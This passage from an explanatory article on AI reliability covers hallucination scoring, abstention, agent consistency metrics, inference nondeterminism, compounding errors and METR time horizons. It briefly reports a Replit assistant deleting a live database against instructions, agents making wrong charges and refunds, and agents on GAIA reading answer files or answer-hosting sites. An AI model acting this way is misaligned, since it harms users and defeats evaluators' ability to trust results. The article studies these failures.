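This is positive exactly when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. So answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance scores −0.2. The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which doesn't match its own formula. For *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 9.

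No single confidence threshold suits every use. A nurse asking about a dose needs a much higher one than someone trying to remember a film title. If the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer, the same model can guess the film title when unsure but abstain on the dose.

### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose a model answers *C* questions correctly and *W* wrongly, and declines to answer *A*. Its accuracy, error rate and abstention rate are *C*, *W* and *A*, each divided by the total number of questions. Its error rate among attempted answers is *W*/(*C* + *W*), which matters most to a user who has just received an answer.

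OpenAI's post compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the last three are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | 26% | 75% |
| Abstention rate | 52% | 1% |
| Error among attempted answers | 54% | 76% |
| Score per 100 questions, penalty 1 | −4 | −51 |
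| Score per 100 questions, penalty 3 | −56 | −201 |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first, although it made nearly three times as many false statements as gpt-5-thinking-mini. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was still wrong in more than half the answers it gave. With either penalty, a program that always says "I don't know" would have scored higher than both models, though neither had been told about a penalty.

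Newer and larger models had the same weakness, even when each prompt stated the scoring rule. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran the 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not often enough. At thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that more than a quarter of the attempted answers were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9.

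Definitions of a "hallucination rate" also vary. According to the technology website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 achieved a record accuracy of 57% in April 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate appears to be a share of the 43% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, since the two figures add up to more than 100% and cannot both be shares of all questions. On that reading, GPT-5.5 answered roughly 38% of all questions wrongly and declined about 5%, so about 40% of its attempted answers were wrong. These estimates are rough because the figures are second-hand.

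The same website calls the result structurally inevitable and credits the *Nature* article with explaining why. But the article attributes hallucination to training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

### What retrieval and reasoning change

With retrieval, a model can answer from a document in its context when the fact is missing from its weights, and no theorem requires errors in that case. Kalai and Vempala note that a database can help even if it contains only training text, since the weights may not have stored all of it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations.

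How many false statements remain depends on what the system does when the search fails. Suppose, in a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a model knows the answers to 400 and a search finds the answers to another 500. If the model guesses at the last 100 and gets ten right, its accuracy is 91% and it makes 90 false statements. If it abstains, its accuracy is 90% and it makes none. Scoring by accuracy therefore still favours guessing. Search also introduces errors from bad sources, and it doesn't correct mistakes such as the miscounted letters.

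OpenAI writes that some models now get close to 100% on SimpleQA, which leaves little room for hallucination on that test. But its questions were chosen because they have clear, known answers, and success on them does not extend to all questions. Some questions have no recorded answer, and others are too ambiguous to answer without asking what the user meant.

Reasoning helps when a model would otherwise make a mistake working out an answer. For isolated facts, its main possible benefit is that the model may get better at declining to answer when it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and suggested that the reasoning models might be using the extra computation to recognise what they did not know. This effect is not dependable, since the four models that scored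 below zero in the *Nature* experiment were all reasoning models, and Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which neither scale nor longer reasoning reliably fixed the failure to abstain.

### The price of abstention

A model can always make fewer false statements by answering fewer questions, so a fair test has to count the correct answers it withholds. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) first let a model answer or decline, then made it give a best guess for every question it had declined. These guesses show whether the withheld answers would have been right or wrong.

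The I-CALM paper tested several ways of encouraging GPT-5 mini to abstain on PopQA, a set of questions that emphasises little-known facts. One told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The paper's method, I-CALM, asks the model for a confidence level, tells it that a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.4, and adds five principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. A third method asks for the model's confidence and keeps only the most confident answers, matching the number I-CALM gave. The table converts the results into answers per 100 questions and adds scores under two penalties.

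| Method | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Error among attempted | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 45 | 52 | 3 | 53% | −6 | −110 |
| "I don't know" prompt | 23 | 6 | 71 | 22% | 16 | 3 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 | 36% | 16 | −24 |
| Most confident answers only | 38 | 18 | 44 | 32% | 20 | −16 |

The simple prompt eliminated 45 of the 52 false answers, but also 23 correct ones, about half of those the model could have given. I-CALM eliminated 32 false answers and nine correct ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. With no penalty for false answers, the plain question scores highest. With a penalty of 1, the confidence ranking does, and with a penalty of 3, only the very cautious prompt scores above zero.

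Simple prompts also affect models very differently. Given the "I don't know" instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, while a small Llama model answered only 0.2%. Averaged over the three models, I-CALM was 28.7% better than the strongest comparable method at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, although the confidence ranking did better on GPT-5 mini.

GPT-5 mini remained overconfident. Under the points promised in I-CALM, answering beats abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 70%. A model that judged its chances correctly and followed this rule would be wrong in fewer than 30% of its attempted answers, but GPT-5 mini was wrong in 36%.

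Access to a model's inner workings allows more selective abstention. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small additional network on the components they identified. The network's decisions about whether to answer were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own leaning, and it made 2.5 times fewer unnecessary refusals. The gains carried over to test sets it had not seen and to models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. Outside users cannot apply this method to closed models because it requires reading internal activations.

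In another method, which Kalai and colleagues tested in the *Nature* experiment, a model generates two independent answers and then judges whether they agree. If they disagree, the system abstains. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who ranks systems by ordinary accuracy would reject it. It also takes three calls to the model instead of one. When the prompt stated the penalty for errors and the score included it, the method beat the unmodified model at every penalty tested, including zero. With no penalty, the system never abstained and used the extra call to choose the better of its two answers.

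## Reliability: whether a system succeeds every time

Average accuracy does not show whether a system fails on the same tasks every time or at random on any of them. Suppose system A has a 90% chance of success at every task on every attempt, while system B always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. Both have an average accuracy of 90%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
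| pass^8 (all eight attempts at a task succeed) | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 (at least one of eight succeeds) | 0.99999999 | 0.90 |
| Majority vote of three attempts | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

For A, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of runs in which the system solves a given task. A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half the runs succeed. A's outcome consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64.

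B's developers can test each task once to find the ones it fails, and then send those tasks to a person. Testing A in this way doesn't show which tasks it will fail later. But if software can recognise a wrong answer, as when tests check a program, A can try again and may succeed. Retrying never helps B, because it fails the same tasks every time.

Real models seem to fall between systems A and B. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a data vendor's report on its own benchmark, found that pass^5 was 11 to 23 points below the single-attempt score for most models. A system like A with a single-attempt score between 30% and 90% would lose about 30 points or more, and a system like B would lose none.

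### Twelve measurements

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues that this definition does not yet transfer to AI agents. Nobody has settled which tasks and conditions an agent will face, or what counts as a failure, since an agent may reach the right result by unsafe means.

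They instead measure four properties that recur in the standards of aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Consistency is whether repeated runs turn out alike. Robustness is whether the agent still performs well when wording or data formats change or tools are faulty. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety depends on how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

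The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 questions from GAIA that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench's airline tasks simulate customers who ask an agent to book, change or cancel flights. The team kept 26 of the 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

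According to the paper, the team ran each task five times with identical wording. They also tried five paraphrases of each task, changed the format of the data, and made tool calls fail at random. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then judged whether the agent had broken rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity.

The scores below come from the team's online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* and are averages across the two benchmarks. Claude 3 Haiku is the oldest model in the study, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The best possible score is always 1.

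| Metric | How it works | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 | Range of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy (for comparison)* | Share of tasks solved | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.17–0.80 |
| Outcome consistency | Mean of (2p̂ − 1)² | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55–0.87 |
| Action types | Similarity between runs in how often each kind of action occurs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.77–0.90 |
| Action order | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 |
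| Resource use | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68–0.81 |
| Tool faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Data formats | The same ratio with altered formats | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Paraphrases | The same ratio with reworded tasks | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.36–0.93 |
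| Discrimination | Chance that a random success had higher confidence than a random failure | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.54–0.75 |
| Brier score | 1 − mean squared difference between confidence and outcome | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Harm | 1 − mean severity of the violations | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It was 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.84 for GPT-5.5. The team leaves safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster, and reports it separately as

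$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even in 2024, so the two columns exaggerate how much time alone has changed.

### What improved and what did not

Agents now break far fewer rules, but the violations that remain are only slightly less severe. On τ-bench, the tracker's pages show violations in 64% of tasks for Claude 3 Haiku and 5% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The average severity was 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.63 for GPT-5.2, on a scale where a low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all models.

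Calibration on τ-bench rose from 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.73 for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 doesn't seem to be less confident. Rabanser and colleagues found every agent severely overconfident on this benchmark. If an agent's confidence is always too high, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. That is 20.5% + 67.1% = 87.6% for Claude 3 Haiku and 60.3% + 27.2% = 87.5% for GPT-5.2. Calibration improved because accuracy rose while average confidence stayed about the same. Confidence did change in some other models. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, is consistently underconfident on GAIA.

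An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is well calibrated, but its confidence does not help a user decide which results to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate model in the study, which solved 80% of tasks, scored 0.54. On τ-bench, most models did no better than chance. On GAIA, discrimination has not improved noticeably and is worse in some of the newest models.

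Outcome consistency has also improved little, though the metric gives a system full credit for failing a task every time. Claude 3 Haiku therefore scored higher than GPT-5.5 despite solving only a sixth of its tasks. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.761 for outcome consistency, close to GPT-5.2's 0.795.

These scores appear to come from three runs per task, not five. No whole number of successes in 130 attempts (26 tasks, five runs each) rounds to an accuracy of 20.5% or 60.3%, but 16 and 47 successes in 78 attempts do. With three runs, a task scores 1 for consistency if every run has the same result and 1/9 otherwise, so the consistency scores correspond to 19 unanimous tasks for Claude 3 Haiku and 20 for GPT-5.2, a difference of only one task. Yet the same figures imply that the number of tasks a user could count on at least quadrupled, because Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in all three runs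 on at most three tasks, while GPT-5.2 did so on at least 12.

Using few runs also inflates the score. An agent that solves every task half the time should score 0, but it would average 0.2 over five runs and 0.33 over three, because small samples are often lopsided. The formula in the preprint instead made scores too low by giving zero to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome. The team corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake.

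Across runs, agents varied the order of their actions more than the actions themselves, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs differ more.

The near-perfect scores for tool faults are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. The protocol makes 20% of calls fail at first, but in the published pseudocode the test software then retries each failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) remain after these retries, so the agent has to deal with a failure in about 2% of calls.

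### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software chooses among likely tokens. At zero, the software always chooses the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. The text often varies anyway, even when nobody has changed the model.

The variation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with the two small numbers, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

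In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab rejected the common explanation that a language model's outputs vary for the same input mainly because a graphics processor does many additions in parallel and combines the results in whatever order they finish (quoted in Willison, 2025). One pass through a model usually contains no additions whose order depends on which processor core finishes first.

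Varying server load may explain why the same prompt can produce different answers. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with traffic. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding in one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. This usually makes no difference to the text. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can reverse their order, and every later token is then based on different text. An agent might then run a different search and read different web pages.

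The remedy is to do the sums in the same order whatever the batch size, and Thinking Machines Lab released code that does so. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an article by Morph, which sells a code-editing model, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs without the remedy and identical outputs with it, at an overhead of about 34%. Engineering can therefore remove this kind of variation, with some overhead. The problem isn't specific to transformers, since any network that uses rounded numbers and varying batches could have it.

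Users of a closed model depend on its provider to apply the remedy, and an agent that browses the web will still encounter pages that have changed. Rabanser and colleagues could not set the temperature for reasoning models, so they kept the providers' default settings. Their consistency scores for these models may therefore reflect ordinary random sampling as well as rounding.

Removing all this variation would not make an agent more accurate. System A would then always succeed or always fail at a given prompt, so its pass^8 would rise from 0.43 to about 0.90 while its accuracy stayed at 90%. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund would refuse it every time the customer sent the same message.

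### Sensitivity to wording

Even a deterministic agent may give a different answer if the customer phrases the message differently. To test this, the team used GPT-4o to reword each task the way people type, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals.

The models kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy when prompts were paraphrased. The agent that ranks first for overall reliability kept only 84%. The losses were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. An agent that misreads a GAIA question can run an entirely different search, while a reworded τ-bench request still leads to a small set of valid actions. Claude 3 Haiku scored a perfect 1.00 for paraphrases on τ-bench, but its accuracy was only 20.5%, which left little room for a drop.

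Some of the apparent sensitivity may come from the test. The software discarded only paraphrases shorter than ten characters, so those it kept may have left out information that the agent needed. Accuracy also varies between runs with identical wording. Because the ratio cannot exceed 1, chance drops in accuracy lower the score, but chance gains do not raise it.

Running each paraphrase several times would separate the two causes. Suppose an agent attempts ten paraphrases of one task, ten times each, and fails 10 of the 100 attempts. If the failures are spread evenly over the paraphrases, wording is not the cause. If they all come from one paraphrase, wording is the cause, and batch-independent arithmetic would not prevent them.

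### Will capability bring reliability?

Rabanser and colleagues agree that a system with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, so its reliability would need no separate attention. But they say that current agents are far from that accuracy and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

The formula for outcome consistency implies that an agent with average accuracy *a* scores at least (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so only near-perfect accuracy guarantees high consistency. GPT-5.5 solved 63% of GAIA tasks, which guarantees a score of only about 0.07.

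Accuracy alone can account for GPT-5.2's better calibration score on τ-bench, which supports the objection. But the discrimination results count against the objection, because the most accurate model's confidence scores barely separated its successes from its failures.

Variation can also be useful. A brainstorming tool that always gave the same ideas would be a poor one, and an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. The reinforcement learning described earlier also depends on variation, because it compares 16 answers to the same problem and would learn nothing if they were all identical. Rabanser and colleagues let users leave out a metric that conflicts with their purpose, which is reasonable but means that the overall score can measure different things in different applications.

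A more serious weakness is that the team used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. The results depend heavily on the benchmark. The tracker's page for GPT-5.5 gives consistency scores of 0.61 and 0.84, and the lower one appears to be for GAIA. The scaffold can matter as much. In a December 2025 post collected on the Princeton team's *Insights* page, Sayash Kapoor declared that Claude Opus 4.5 with an updated scaffold had solved CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. About a week earlier, he had published lower results for the same model.

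The GAIA scaffold also had faults, which the team fixed for the final version. Agents could open a file that contained the right answers, and many went straight to websites that host those answers. Agents also failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. It also proposes testing whether agents that act on the outside world can recover from failures and remain under human control.

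### How far from aviation standards?

The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues give a limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 for the strictest level of IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 4% of its tasks. These rates are not directly comparable, because most rule violations are far from catastrophic and a task is not an hour of flight, but they differ by several orders of magnitude.

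Current tests are too small to show that an agent meets such a standard. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 independent tasks without a failure. After 130 tasks without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 2.3%. By the same calculation, confirming the aviation target would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

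Aviation engineers therefore rely on more than testing. They analyse how each part can fail, and they duplicate critical parts. Two independent parts that each fail once in 100,000 uses fail together only once in ten billion. Duplicating a language model is less effective, because models often share training data and tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of three raises system A's accuracy from 90% to 97% but leaves B's at 90%, because B fails consistently, which also makes its failures easy to find.

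A human reviewer can provide the independent check that the system lacks. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers have widely adopted coding assistants despite their errors, because someone reviews the code before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

The severity of failures matters as much as their number. In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although it had been instructed not to. One such failure can do more harm than misfiling thousands of documents, and a test with a few dozen tasks will probably miss it. Giving the assistant read-only access to the database would have prevented the deletion, no matter how often the model made mistakes.

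## How errors accumulate over long tasks

A long task gives an AI system more chances to fail. Since 2023 Yann LeCun has argued that this rules out long, correct outputs from autoregressive models, because each new token may contain an error. If each step fails with probability *e*, independently of the others, and nothing repairs a failure, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n$$

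*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) illustrates the argument with an error rate of 1% per step. A chain of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. To have a 50% chance of completing 1,000 steps, a system needs an error rate of about 0.07% per step (1 − 0.5^(1/1000)).

The formula is not specific to transformers and applies equally to a person copying out a long number. The argument therefore depends on whether its two premises hold for language models, namely that errors are independent and that they are never corrected.

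### Independence and repair

Suppose a model writes a ten-item parts list and gets each item right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole list is right 35% of the time. If every error comes from misreading the same requirement, the items are all right or all wrong together, and the list is right 90% of the time. If each item is right with probability *p*, the chance that two items are both right is *p*² plus the covariance between them, which is positive when errors cluster. Clustering therefore makes perfect lists more common, but the faulty lists contain more errors on average. This conflicts with the warning in *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) that clustered errors can also make perfect lists less common than independent errors would.

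Error rates also differ between steps. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that a few key tokens account for most of the risk of error. Suppose 50 tokens out of 1,000 each have a 1% error rate and the rest each have a 0.001% error rate. The text is then fully correct 60% of the time, compared with almost 0% if every token had a 1% error rate. The chance of success still falls exponentially as the number of key tokens grows. The paper also cites a finding that 96% of the attention in Llama 3 goes to about 1% of the context, but this does not show where the model makes mistakes.

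The assumption that nothing repairs a failure matters more. *Faith and Fate* (2023), the paper that reported Dziri's multiplication tests, includes a version of the argument with recovery. Let *s*ₙ be the chance that the work is correct after *n* steps, ε the chance of a new error, and *c* the largest chance of getting from a wrong state back to a right one in a single step. Then

$$s_n \le (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

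As *n* grows, the upper limit on success approaches *c*/(*c* + ε), which is zero without recovery. With a 1% error rate and a 10% chance of recovery at each step, this value is 0.10/0.11, or about 91%, however long the task. Even a modest ability to notice and fix mistakes therefore removes the exponential decline.

Models can revise earlier statements in a chain of thought, and agents can read an error message and try again. But some actions, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, cannot be undone.

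### Errors that breed errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured how well models carry out long instructions. Each model received a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At every turn, it had to look up the words named in the prompt and report a running total of their numbers. The task required no planning or recall of facts, so a wrong total meant a failure of execution.

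Small improvements in accuracy at each step have large effects on a long task. If each step fails independently with probability *e*, a system has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *e*) steps, or roughly 0.69/*e* when *e* is small.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with even odds |
|---|---|
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

A system with 99.9% accuracy per step can handle tasks ten times longer than one with 99%, but a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. Such small gains can give the impression that progress has slowed, which is the "illusion" in the paper's title.

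However, the models' accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because their own mistakes remained in the context. Inserting wrong answers into the history made later answers worse. The paper calls this weakness self-conditioning. Larger models still had it, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

The team also manually examined failed runs on three agent benchmarks. About 20% of the failures on GAIA resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. These estimates are rough because deciding whether a step was correct required judgement.

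The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so mistakes earlier in the answer should not affect whether a model gets it right. Yet *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) found that models predicted the last digit more accurately when the preceding digits were correct. One explanation it offers is that a model that has started a wrong answer continues with wrong digits.

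*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches how quickly such an effect could grow. If every earlier error adds a fixed amount *c* to the chance of another, the error rate at step *t* is roughly *q*(1 + *c*)^(*t*−1), where *q* is the starting rate. With *q* at 0.1% and *c* at 0.01, the rate reaches 2% by step 300. The paper did not fit this equation to data, so the numbers are only an illustration.

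Self-conditioning makes recovery from an error less likely, and the more optimistic formula depends on recovery. It does not change the chance of a perfect run, which contains no errors to copy. A scaffold can limit this effect by removing old mistakes from the context.

### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve predicts success half the time. The agent may take much less time.

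Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the decline. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting *S*(*t*) to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

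$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would then succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the measured horizon was 15 minutes. Across AI models, however, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas Ord's model predicts a factor of about three.

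Claude Opus 4.5 departed further from the prediction. METR (2026) lists its 50% horizon on the older set of tasks as 289 minutes. The predicted 80% horizon is therefore 93 minutes, but the measured one was 27 minutes. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and even at the lower end the predicted 80% horizon would be 35 minutes.

### What the gap may mean

One interpretation is that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis:

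$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

The parameter λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when κ equals 1 and declines when κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord withdrew his hypothesis of a constant hazard because of these results. With κ at 0.6, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, which is much closer to 27 minutes.

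A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same result even if the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is then about 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon about 44 minutes. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, so the tasks the agent has not yet failed are increasingly the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

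In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that curves like METR's are always compatible with a hazard that rises within each task, so they cannot confirm Hamilton's interpretation. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the hazard within each task is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. For leading models, the chance of two successes typically matched the chance of one success on tasks only 1.3 times as long in METR's older data and 1.4 times as long in the newer data. A hazard that rises during a task would produce this result, contrary to Hamilton's interpretation.

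It would also happen if long tasks were harder for AI than the time people take to complete them suggests. When Zhao restricted the newer data to tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the estimates for leading models no longer ruled out a constant hazard. Researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths to distinguish between these explanations.

Part of the gap comes from a mistake in METR's curve-fitting software, which until March 2026 made the curves too flat and generally lowered the 80% horizons. But Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar gap after the correction. METR's Alexander Barry (2026) gives its 50% horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes, and his figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, compared with nearly four hours under a constant hazard.

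Failures on very short tasks seem to explain much of the difference. METR fits a curve that has a strong model almost never failing tasks of a few minutes, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When Barry changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours, closer to the 2.9 hours that a constant hazard would then predict. Occasional failures on easy tasks, unrelated to length, may therefore explain more of the gap than anything that happens late in a task.

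### How far the horizons can be trusted

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and none took longer than 30 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quoted METR's David Rein stressing that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

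Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Progress from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In METR's January 2026 estimates, the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

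In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

For work that requires 99% success, estimates of the horizon are close to guesswork. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the value from METR's curve, and both curves fit the data about equally well. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

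### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of *n* disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the task while the rules stay the same.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this and other puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). As they added disks, the accuracy of reasoning models fell to zero, even when the prompt included the method for solving it. They concluded that the models had a fundamental limit in reasoning.

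The compounding formula predicts a similar collapse even if a model understands large puzzles as well as small ones. A model that makes one mistake per 1,000 moves would solve 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. But the formula does not explain another of Apple's findings, that the models wrote fewer reasoning tokens on the hardest puzzles, although they had room for more.

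Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected that the full list of moves could exceed the models' output limits and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He also reported that models could write a short program that prints the moves. This is good evidence that the models had learned the method, but no evidence that they could carry out thousands of moves themselves, as a model must when no program can do the work.

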